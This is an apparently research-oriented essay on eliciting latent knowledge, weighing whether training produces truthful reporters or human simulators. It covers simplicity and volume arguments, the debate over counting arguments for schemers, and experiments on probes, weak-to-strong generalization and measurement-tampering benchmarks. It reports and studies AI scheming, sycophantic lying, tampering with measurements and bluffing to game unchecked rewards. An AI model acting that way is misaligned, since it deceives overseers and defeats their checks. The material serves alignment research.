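Comparing answers across many scenes can make the simulator's task harder. Christiano and colleagues describe an action that looks innocent but corrupts the camera. After this action, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is successfully protected, so the diamond will look safe about half of the time. People don't know what the action does, so whenever the diamond looks safe they consider the two explanations equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering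 in 25% of scenes and a safe diamond in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%, whereas independent events would coincide in about 6%. The truthful reporter gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond and 0.5% for both, as independence requires. A penalty on the simulator's correlation would therefore favour the truthful reporter.

A bad reporter could correct its answers to remove such correlations, but it would have to find out where the human model goes wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice as large as the human's might be enough to find enough of the errors, and the computation it needs wouldn't increase with the size of the predictor.

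The Alignment Research Center later received 197 proposals in its contest. Several of its counterexamples begin with a human simulator that is much simpler and faster than the truthful reporter, then disguise it. For example, one proposal was to detect a simulator by how easily another network could use its internal states to predict human behaviour, but a simulator that scrambled those states would pass the test. If the plain simulator is 1,000 bits simpler than the truthful reporter and the disguise adds 300 bits, the disguised simulator is still 700 bits simpler. These counterexamples show how a simulator could avoid detection if it were much simpler than the truthful reporter, but they assume that difference in simplicity.

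### When the labellers make mistakes

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. The simulator can copy labellers' systematic mistakes, such as always overlooking a certain kind of fake screen, without becoming more complex. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong button, neither reporter can predict the slip, so both have to treat it as an exception.

A strictly truthful reporter can't fit data that contains systematic mistakes, but a truthful reporter with a list of exceptions can. Each exception adds about 13 bits, enough to pick out one of 10,000 training examples, so a truthful reporter that started out 100 bits simpler than the simulator would no longer be simpler after eight or nine systematic mistakes. A rule such as "say yes if the screen is good enough to fool a labeller" may describe the exceptions in fewer bits than a list. The simplest way to fit systematic mistakes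 can therefore be to adopt part of the simulator, which makes the reporter wrong about good screens in general.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat label errors as the lesser problem. If training favours the truthful reporter when the labels are perfect, it will also do so with some small number of errors. They propose several ways to stay within that margin:

- Count an answer as wrong only if a person is sure that another answer is better. The truthful reporter then pays nothing for disagreeing with a doubtful label.
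- Train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and drop the label if the person becomes unsure. To collect a billion labels without an error, the error rate has to be about one in a billion.
- Look for the few training examples that have an unusually large influence on answers about tampered scenes, and check or remove them. If a handful of errors tips the balance towards the simulator, those examples should stand out.

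These methods make errors rarer, but complex translation remains a problem. Christiano and colleagues expect the reporter to need a lot of data when translation is complex compared with the predictor. More labels mean more chances for error, so clean labels are probably hardest to get in the cases where the simulator is already simpler.

### How much volume a few bits are worth

Nobody has measured the description length of either reporter, so these numbers are only illustrative. If each additional bit halves the volume, a reporter that is 10 bits simpler has 2^10 = 1,024 times the volume. Volume may fall more slowly in real networks, so the table also shows the odds if it halves only with every second bit.

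| Difference in description length | Odds if volume halves with every bit | Odds if it halves with every two bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 50 bits | about 10^15 to 1 | about 34 million to 1 |

A difference of ten bits is tiny for descriptions that may take thousands. If the two reporters differ by as much as long descriptions usually do, one of them has practically all the volume. Nearly all training runs would then return the same kind of reporter, and repeating the training would not turn a bad result into a good one. Someone who can't tell which reporter is simpler might give each a 50% chance of being the one that nearly all runs return.

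The number of possible human simulators favours simulation less than some people expect. There is only one truthful reporter, and we can modify a human simulator in a huge number of ways that leave its answers on the training scenes unchanged, but each modification makes the description longer. If 4,096 variants each need 12 more bits than the original simulator, each has 1/4,096 of its volume, so together they have the same volume as the original. If the two original reporters are equally complex, these variants raise the odds in favour of simulation only from 1:1 to 2:1. If the truthful reporter is 10 bits simpler than the original simulator, they lower the odds in its favour from 1,024:1 to 512:1.

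More variants would add more volume, but the gain is limited. There are at most 2^k variants with k extra bits (4,096 for 12 bits), and together they add at most the original volume. If every length from 1 to 100 extra bits had its full number of variants, the total would be 101 times the original volume, which is equivalent to making the original less than 7 bits simpler. The truthful reporter also has variants, and those that differ only in irrelevant ways add to its volume.

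Christiano and colleagues mention a bad variant of the truthful reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", though they expect realistic training to avoid it. Suppose there are 4,096 such variants, each needing 12 more bits than the truthful reporter and each failing under a different condition that never occurs in training. Half of the combined volume of the truthful reporter and its variants then belongs to reporters that fail under some condition. But only one variant gives a wrong answer to any one question, so the chance of an error on that question is 1 in 8,192. The variants are therefore a serious problem if the reporter must never fail, but a much smaller one if it only has to answer a single question about the diamond.

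### Starting from a trained predictor

These calculations treat the reporter as a random network, but training a reporter starts from a predictor that already works. If the predictor's weights stay fixed and only the added part has random weights, a reporter's volume is the share of the added part's settings that produce it. The argument that functions of large volume have short descriptions still applies, as long as the bits needed to describe the predictor aren't counted. We then compare how many additional bits each reporter needs once the predictor is given.

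A predictor whose videos contain people probably has a model of how people think, because it has to predict what they do. The human simulator can reuse that model instead of containing its own, which weakens the argument that the truthful reporter is simpler. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. They focus on simulators that build their own human model, because a method that prevents reuse may still allow a reporter to build a new one. Reuse matters more for predicting what ordinary training will produce, since it could remove most of the simulator's complexity.

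Carlsmith makes the same point about the goals of AI systems in *Scheming AIs*. He asks whether systems might behave well in training to gain power later, and one argument for expecting this is that harmful goals could be simpler than the intended ones. He estimates how many parameters the concept of honesty takes up by assuming that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts of this complexity, which gives at most a million parameters per concept. But a model that understands its training already has the concept, so a goal based on it needs only the extra parameters required to refer to it.

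Carlsmith thinks that picking out one of a model's concepts probably takes a very small share of its parameters. Even if the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the label takes up one twenty-billionth of the model. He offers this estimate as a rough guide and doubts that real networks work with such labels.

The share of the network that an algorithm uses matters if simple algorithms win because they leave more parameters free for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. But if they win because they fill a larger volume of parameter space, and each extra bit halves that volume, a 50-bit difference means odds of about 10^15 to 1, however many other parameters the network has. So even if two goals or two reporters differ by a negligible part of the network's capacity, guess-and-check may find one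 far more often than the other.

For reporters, the idea suggests comparing how many bits it takes to refer to "what is in the vault" and to "what a person would believe is in the vault". If the predictor represents both, each may take only a few bits, and we can no longer use the general arguments about dictionaries and human models to determine which takes fewer. If the predictor represents the vault in terms of atoms but has a compact model of people, the simulator has the advantage. A predictor trained on scenes without people would have no human model for the simulator to use, which favours the truthful reporter.

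Training often adjusts the predictor's own weights too. The relevant volume may then be the volume close to the starting weights, which can differ greatly from the volume at random initialization. For example, suppose the two-weight unit starts from weights of 2 and −1, and we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each weight until the unit fits the training example "(1,1) gives 1". The table compares the results with those from drawing weights from the usual standard normal distribution, and with those from starting at −1 and 2.

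| Label pattern | Random initialization | Noise around (2, −1) | Noise around (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 101 | 25% | 97.5% | below 0.0001% |
| 011 | 25% | below 0.0001% | 97.5% |

Depending on the column, the dangerous pattern 011 is either almost impossible or almost certain, even though all three columns use the same architecture and training example. The width of the noise also matters, because very wide noise moves the figures back towards those for random initialization. For a large network, nobody knows which width best represents the changes that training makes.

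Evidence from randomly initialized networks is therefore of limited use here. It supports the idea that functions with short descriptions occupy large volumes of parameter space, but the length of each reporter's description depends on what the predictor has already learned. As the predictor improves, its internal concepts could move closer to ours or further away, and its model of people could also improve.

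### Counting possibilities instead of measuring them

Some arguments for expecting bad models count possibilities instead of comparing description lengths. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The best-known example concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. A great many goals could lead a system to scheme, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

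Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems. By the same reasoning, training should almost never produce a network that can add, but in this case it did.

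They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50%. If a falling die were equally likely to end up in any orientation, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

Counting functions as in the parody would give no reason to expect the human simulator more than the truthful reporter, even if the method were sound. A reporter answering 100 yes-or-no questions about tampered scenes could give 2^100 possible sets of answers, and the truthful reporter and the human simulator each give one of them. If every set is equally likely, each of the two has a probability of about 10^−30, and the expected result is a reporter that gets about half of the answers right by chance.

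Evan Hubinger, who has argued that schemers may be simpler than other models, answered that we should count algorithms or, ideally, parameter settings instead of functions, though he thinks we don't understand parameter space well enough to do this effectively. His answer deals with the parody, because the functions that can add take up a far larger share of parameter space than of the set of all functions. But it also gives up the main attraction of counting. If we weight parameter settings by their probability at initialization, we no longer need the principle of indifference, but we have to estimate volumes, which nobody has done for schemers or for reporters.

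Carlsmith describes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on equal probabilities. If many different goals would make a system scheme, training can select the simplest of them. He imagines goals as entries in a numbered list, where lower numbers take fewer bits to write down. If the intended goal is number 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100, the scheming goal takes about 7 fewer bits. If each extra bit halves the volume, the odds favor the scheming goal by about 126 to 1.

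This argument is stronger than one that counts variants of a single simulator, because a variant always needs more bits than the original, while an unrelated alternative may need fewer. Instead of translating truthfully, a reporter could fit the easy scenes by giving the beliefs of one particular labeller, the beliefs of a typical person, or whatever answer an automatic judge would accept. The more such alternatives there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simpler than truthful translation. But Carlsmith's list is only a toy example, and the argument works only if the alternatives vary widely in length.

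### What "simple" has to mean

Carlsmith also warns against defining simplicity in a way that makes the argument circular. In a murder case, "a man did it" is more probable than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it", and we might call it simpler for that reason. But then "simpler hypotheses are more probable" is true by definition. He calls this "trivial simplicity". If we call the human simulator simple because training would probably find it, we can't then use its simplicity to predict that training will find it. Belrose and Pope similarly object that simplicity, understood as description length in an efficient language, is only another word for likelihood.

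The experiments with random Boolean networks avoid this circularity because researchers computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each function without using its volume. We need an equally independent measure for reporters. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that does the same thing as the network from the number of parameters the network uses. These two measures could rank the reporters differently. A translation rule might take one line of code and still need many parameters if the network has no efficient way to carry out the operation in that line.

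In the discussion of the essay, Belrose said she would be "shocked" if the bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The counts of small networks don't settle this, because larger volume went with low values on several measures at once, any of which might be the one that matters. In their essay, Belrose and Pope point to a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. They argue that this makes schemers unlikely, since a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it gets a chance to escape.

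The same bias may favour the truthful reporter. The Alignment Research Center describes a series of thefts in which a robber puts up a screen with a fake picture, faster each time. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the truthful reporter's answer is "no diamond" for both, while the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "no" to "yes".

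This works only if the predictor represents similar events by similar internal states. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences could represent opposite facts by states that differ only in the word "not", and the truthful reporter would then have to give opposite answers for nearly identical states. So two plausible definitions of simplicity can rank the same pair of reporters differently. Anyone who uses simplicity to predict which reporter training finds has to choose a definition in advance and show that it predicts volume in networks of the relevant kind.

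### A measurement that could decide between them

Researchers could compare the two reporters directly in a simulated vault, where they know both what happened and what a person watching the video would believe. They would train a predictor and then freeze its weights. They would then train one reporter on the true answers for both easy and tampered scenes, and another with the same architecture on what the person would believe about those scenes. In each reporter, the part added to the predictor would start from random weights.

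One way to measure the complexity of each rule in bits is to reveal its labels one at a time. The reporter predicts each label before it is revealed, then trains on it along with the earlier ones. Each label adds log2(1/p) bits to the total, where p is the probability the reporter gave to that label. A probability of 50% adds 1 bit, and 90% adds 0.15 bits. A rule that is easy to state in terms of the predictor has a low total because the reporter needs few labels before its predictions become confident. If the total were 310 bits for the human beliefs and 300 for the true answers, the truthful reporter would be about 10 bits simpler given this predictor.

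The order of the labels and the choice of optimizer would affect these totals, and 10 bits could easily be within the error. A low total also shows that gradient training finds the rule quickly, but the rule could still take up a small volume. Estimating the volume of each kind of reporter, among the settings of the added part that fit the easy scenes, would check this. The estimate has to cover all the settings that produce each kind of reporter, because a single trained example could come from an unusually small or large region.

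The comparison would be most informative across predictors of increasing size. If the argument about dictionaries is right, the truthful reporter should grow more complex as the predictor grows, and eventually become more complex than the human simulator. If larger predictors instead represent diamonds and robbers more clearly, the truthful reporter should become simpler. Comparing predictors trained with and without people in their scenes would show how much simpler the human simulator is when the predictor already contains a model of humans.

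## What experiments show when labels and truth come apart

Researchers have built small experiments in which training could produce either a truthful reporter or a human simulator. Each experiment has a stand-in for the truth, a stand-in for the fallible human, and some test cases where the two give different answers. Some experiments use only correct labels, like those for the easy scenes of the SmartVault. In others, the labels include the supervisor's mistakes, so training can produce a truthful model only if the model doesn't fit the labels perfectly. There is still little recent work with correct labels on easy cases, although this setup is the closest to the reporter problem.

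### Correct labels on easy cases

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a direct test that uses only a prompt. The prompt contains a few claims labelled true or false, and each is what it seems. For example, "The Renaissance began in Japan" sounds false and is false. The model then judges claims where first impressions mislead, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true. A fallible human who goes by what sounds right would misjudge these claims. During pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the model switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounds true. The examples in the prompt fit both rules, so the preference came from the pretrained model.

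Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more methods, many of them based on linear probes. A linear probe is a very small reporter, a single layer of weights that turns a model's internal activations into one score, here for how true a statement is. They trained one probe with correct labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of two numbers. Other methods used no labels, and some looked for directions in the activations that separate a statement from its opposite.

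The hard task was to pick the correct solution to a school math problem from two options. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The easy task, comparing numbers, involved no characters, so its labels couldn't rule out following the character's opinion. The methods did worse than on the unmodified problems, and performance dropped most for the features that stood out most to the model. Given political statements from a fact-checking website, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Pooling several probes, or combining easy labels with the unsupervised methods, only partly helped.

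*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a more favourable example, on a task where pretrained models far outperform people. Five annotators got only 60% of the test questions right, and prompts with human labels did not bring out the model's full ability. A method that needs no human labels did better. It failed when the target was a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model connects that preference with good poetry. Elicitation without labels seems to work when truth is already the most prominent feature, and it is unclear whether that holds for a human simulator.

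An older benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to the SmartVault. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and the truth is whether a diamond object is still in the list at the end. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. Someone who trusts these measurements represents the fallible human. The model first learns to predict the measurements, as the predictor does in the original example.

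The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which all three measurements are positive only if the diamond is there, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, the measurements are all positive even though the diamond is gone. In one of these fake positives, the protector rewrites the code behind two of the measurements, and the robber then leaves a rock as hard as a diamond, which makes the third positive. The model easily learns to tell real positives from fake ones when trained on labels for the true state, so it can represent the difference. Without such labels on the untrusted programs, the detection techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) later proposed training on labels from overseers of varying quality and telling the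 model the quality each time. At deployment, the model would be asked for the answer an ideal overseer would give.

Even when labels are correct, training on easy problems doesn't always help with harder ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

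### Probes on models that answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated models' output from their knowledge by fine-tuning 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

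A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer, because the two agree on all of those prompts. Alice's labels contradict Bob's rule, so it is not a rival explanation. On Bob's prompts, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On hard questions, untruthful performance was 0.53 and truthful performance was 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means a score of about 0.79.

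Results varied widely around this average. The same type of probe recovered 92% on chemistry questions and 40% on a set of general science questions. Probes on middle layers usually gave the truth regardless of the model's answer, but probes on later layers generalized less predictably. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, recovered only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's.

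Later work on probes has mixed results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies an exact form of the ambiguity in the experiment with Alice and Bob. It trains a probe on prompts in which the truth fully determines the prescribed answer, so no score on similar examples can show which of the two the probe has learned. The probe may then fail on other kinds of examples, even though another linear probe could still recover the truth.

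*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports such failures in Llama-3.3-70B. All its probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. They didn't detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it mostly ranked falsehoods above true statements. The failure on sycophancy matters most for the reporter problem, because a human simulator also gives people the answers they expect. The probes transferred better between sycophancy and ordinary truths in base models than in models trained further as chat assistants, so this later training may make models represent the two more differently.

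Negation can mislead a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 on. On negated versions of the same facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 got almost everything backwards, but those in the middle layers did well. A probe that tracks whether the words in a sentence belong together would produce the reversed results, and so would one that follows another rule that matches truth when nothing is negated.

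Probes seem to handle negation better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Llama-2-7B did not transfer to negated statements on any of the six topics, while simple probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did on all six. But in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of probes for different tasks pointed in quite different directions and transferred poorly. These results are compatible, because negating a statement changes much less than switching to another task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the probe with a second persona, trained inside the model, that can draw directly on the model's internal states.

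### Labels that contain the supervisor's mistakes

In their main experiment, Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the larger model trained on its labels 75%, and the copy 90%, the larger model has recovered half of the gap between the small model and the copy.

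Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, adding a training term that rewarded confident disagreement with the labels raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

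The students also copied mistakes, agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels would copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

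Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistakes in the labels while keeping their number the same. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor was a linear model that used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce it exactly and hardly improved on it. Students also quickly copied mistakes that follow an easy rule, such as getting the longest questions wrong. The number of mistakes matters less than how easily the student can predict them.

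Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that fits this pattern. In their theory, a network moves from a simple rule to a more complex one only when the bits saved in describing the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe the rule. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and a rule that predicts the mistakes takes 1,000 bits more than the true rule. If the network uses the true rule, recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per label. With 1,000 labels, this adds about 470 bits, so the true rule gives the shorter total description. From about 2,130 labels on, the rule that predicts the mistakes gives the shorter total. If that rule takes only 100 extra bits, about 213 labels are enough.

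This may be why more data can hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a study of large-scale distillation by Busbridge and co-authors (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that favour stopping training before the student fits the weak labels too closely. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its regression model, brief training on weak labels doesn't converge on the true target no matter how much data there is. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) explains that in linear regression, a student can filter out its teacher's random noise, but the teacher's systematic blind spots limit what the student can learn.

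### Whether larger models copy less

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is reassuring only if human mistakes are as hard for a large model to copy as a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues doubt this, because future models will probably have clear internal representations of human behaviour.

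There was already evidence that models copy human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, and larger models gave fewer truthful answers. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. No supervisor had labelled these questions, so the models had presumably learned the misconceptions from ordinary text. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) points out that human mistakes also tend to be systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning and social bias.

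AI supervisors have this problem too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), student models gained more when they differed more from their supervisors, but more capable models made more similar mistakes. Future supervisors and students may therefore make more of the same mistakes.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how easily language models learn correct methods and human mistakes. Its base models needed 2,000 correct examples per type of math problem to reach 90% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned many human misconceptions from far fewer examples but needed many more for others. So neither correct methods nor mistakes are always easier to learn, although the number of examples a model needs is only an indirect sign of a rule's complexity.

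Accuracy can also collapse when the test data differ from the training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors under these conditions. They combined several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one, which improved results on the shifted data by over 30% compared with other methods. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses the model's internal activations to select which individual labels to trust. Both methods add a way of choosing between labels, so their success doesn't show that ordinary training favors the truth.

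### Training against what a model believes

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on answers that the model already represented as false. On new questions, the fine-tuned model's written answers were about as wrong as those in its training data. In multiple-choice form, the probabilities it gave to the options still distinguished the true answer, so it had learned to give wrong answers without losing the right ones. The more the training answers contradicted the original model's beliefs, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model was on broader tests, with correlations above 0.7 in all four subject areas.

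*Spilling the Beans* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which a model learns to admit that an earlier answer was false. This honesty carried over to other situations when the admissions agreed with the model's beliefs. To separate belief from truth, the experiment used very hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten trials, giving the same false answer at least 70% of the time. The carry-over mostly disappeared when the training admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's beliefs. Much of it returned when the admissions were factually wrong but matched those beliefs. So if a predictor is wrong, a correct label can act as a labelling mistake for a reporter that is meant to translate what the predictor knows.

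In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), the fallible overseer is a reward that can check only one of two answers. A model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. Answering "buggy" earns a reward r if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. Answering "correct" earns a smaller reward b without any check, even when the model is bluffing about a buggy function. If the model finds a valid failing input in a fraction p of its attempts, honesty about buggy functions earns more on average than bluffing when pr is greater than b. One 3-billion-parameter model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b for honesty to earn more.

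Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on school math problems where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Just below 1, training could end in either mostly honest answers or bluffing. At 0.95 on the easier puzzles, all four runs with a real check recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers on the critical cases. Four other runs had the same average reward at the start but rewarded honest answers at random, and all four collapsed into bluffing. With a real check, the model could increase its reward by getting better at honest answers, and it sometimes did so before bluffing had replaced them. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high also did harm. With pr/b at 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

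The order of training mattered too. On harder puzzles with pr/b at 0.92, the model fell to between 4% and 15% honesty when it trained under that reward from the start. When it first trained under a reward given only for valid certificates, it stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. The first stage raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, which lifted pr/b from 0.92 to about 1.07, so honesty then earned more reward than bluffing. The same architecture and final reward can therefore produce either kind of model, depending on earlier training. This doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, which compares models with similarly low loss, because the honest and bluffing models earned different rewards.

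On the easier puzzles, a linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still recover the truth after the model's honesty had fallen sharply. Together with the multiple-choice results for Qwen3.6-27B, this suggests that bad training often changes what a model says more than what it represents. If the model still represents the truth, a truthful reporter could translate it, but training may not find that reporter.

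### What the results say about volume

None of these studies measured the volume or description length of the competing solutions, and no other published study seems to have done so. Inferring a large volume from a good test result would be circular.

Several other causes could explain why models trained on wrong labels sometimes give correct answers. The language models had read a lot of correct human text before the experiments began. Burns and colleagues partly tested this explanation with image models that had learned from photographs without labels. Trained on labels from a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy, two such models reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and their own accuracy when trained on correct labels. So a student can surpass its supervisor without pretraining on labelled answers, though the unlabelled photographs may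 still have made the right categories easy to find. Early stopping, the structure of the mistakes and the choice of layer to probe also affected results. When labels were wrong, the students that surpassed their supervisors didn't fit every training label, so we can't use their success to infer the posterior over models that do.

A small calculation shows how a prominent feature can affect both training and volume. Suppose a probe with two weights reads two activations. One is s when the diamond is there and −s when it is gone, and the other is 1 when the video looks good and −1 when it looks bad. On easy scenes the two always have the same sign, so the training labels can't separate them. On a tampered scene, the activations are −s and 1, and the probe is truthful if it outputs "no". The table compares guess-and-check using normally distributed weights with gradient descent starting from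 weights near zero.

| Size of the truth activation, s | Guess-and-check returns a truthful probe | Gradient descent returns a truthful probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20% | almost never |
| 1 | 50% | depends on the exact start |
| 3 | 80% | almost always |
| 10 | 94% | almost always |

Gradient descent moves the two weights in the proportion s to 1, so it favours the larger activation through both the weight and the input, while guess-and-check favours it only through the input. Even if every trained probe is truthful, truthful probes could therefore make up 80% or 94% of the total volume, and we can't tell which from the training runs alone.

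Mallen and colleagues came close to measuring volume, though that wasn't their aim. As a baseline, they drew ten million random linear probes and used the easy questions only to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". They found that directions carrying useful information about the truth are fairly common, and so are directions that follow the model's output. But they didn't restrict the sample to probes that fit the easy labels, so the result isn't a posterior.

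### An experiment that would join the two lines of work

The vault programs of Roger and colleagues already provide a predictor, easy cases and fake positives. An experiment could add the missing count in four steps:

1. Freeze the predictor and train many linear reporters on the trusted programs alone, each from different random weights, until they make no errors. Record how many of them claim that the diamond is there in the fake positives.
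2. Sample random reporters that also make no errors on the trusted programs, and record the same thing. For a linear reporter this is feasible even when guess-and-check isn't. Any mixture of two fitting sets of weights also fits, so a random walk can move along straight lines through the whole set. Each jump draws its endpoint from the initialization distribution, restricted to the part of the line that fits.
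3. Repeat both counts with less pretraining, with earlier stopping and with some labels replaced by the measurements' wrong verdicts, changing one thing at a time.
4. Replace the measurements with the recorded judgments of people who see only part of each program, since human mistakes may be easier for a language model to represent.

If 95% of trained reporters and 95% of sampled reporters are truthful, volume is enough to explain the result. If 95% of trained reporters but only 60% of sampled ones are truthful, most of the advantage over an even split comes from the optimizer, and a different optimizer might not produce it. If both percentages fall when the predictor has had less pretraining, the predictor's concepts determine which reporter has the larger volume. A reporter with hidden layers would be more realistic, but the set of weights that fit the data is no longer so simple, so step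 2 would require one of the volume estimators developed for whole networks.

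## Measuring the volume of a trained model

To estimate the probability that training returns a bad model, we need the volumes of good and bad models. For a large network, we can't measure these volumes by drawing random parameters, and the random walks used to count whole sets of networks are too slow. It takes less computation to start from one trained network and estimate how much of the parameter space around it gives nearly the same behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose call this amount the network's local volume.

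### From distances to a volume

The trained network is called the anchor. A parameter setting belongs to the anchor's neighbourhood if it and every setting on the straight line between it and the anchor give outputs that differ from the anchor's by less than a chosen tolerance. The local volume is the probability that parameters drawn from the initialization distribution fall inside this neighbourhood.

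Scherlis and Belrose compare outputs using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over a sample of inputs. Their usual tolerance is 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is about the divergence when a yes-or-no prediction moves from 50% to 57%. The method needs no labels because it compares each network only with the anchor.

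It adapts an estimator that Ronny Huang and co-authors published in 2020, and has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction in parameter space, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move away from the anchor in that direction and find the distance r at which the outputs have changed by the tolerance.
3. Add up the initialization density along this line, giving more weight to points further out, because the same spread of directions covers more space there.
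4. Average the results over many directions (usually 100) and multiply by the surface area of a sphere of radius 1.

If the density were the same everywhere, the volume would be the average of r^d, multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1, where d is the number of parameters. But ordinary volume is often infinite. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are blank in every image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without effect. Measuring volume as probability under the initialization distribution keeps it finite, because the total probability is 1.

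### Why the plain version falls short

Suppose a network has two parameters, and its neighbourhood is an ellipse that reaches 1 unit from the anchor along one axis and 100 units along the other. The average of r² over all directions is 100, which gives the correct area. But r² is only about 2 in a direction halfway between the axes, and it exceeds 100 in about 6% of directions. Averaging over a few hundred directions still gives a reasonable estimate.

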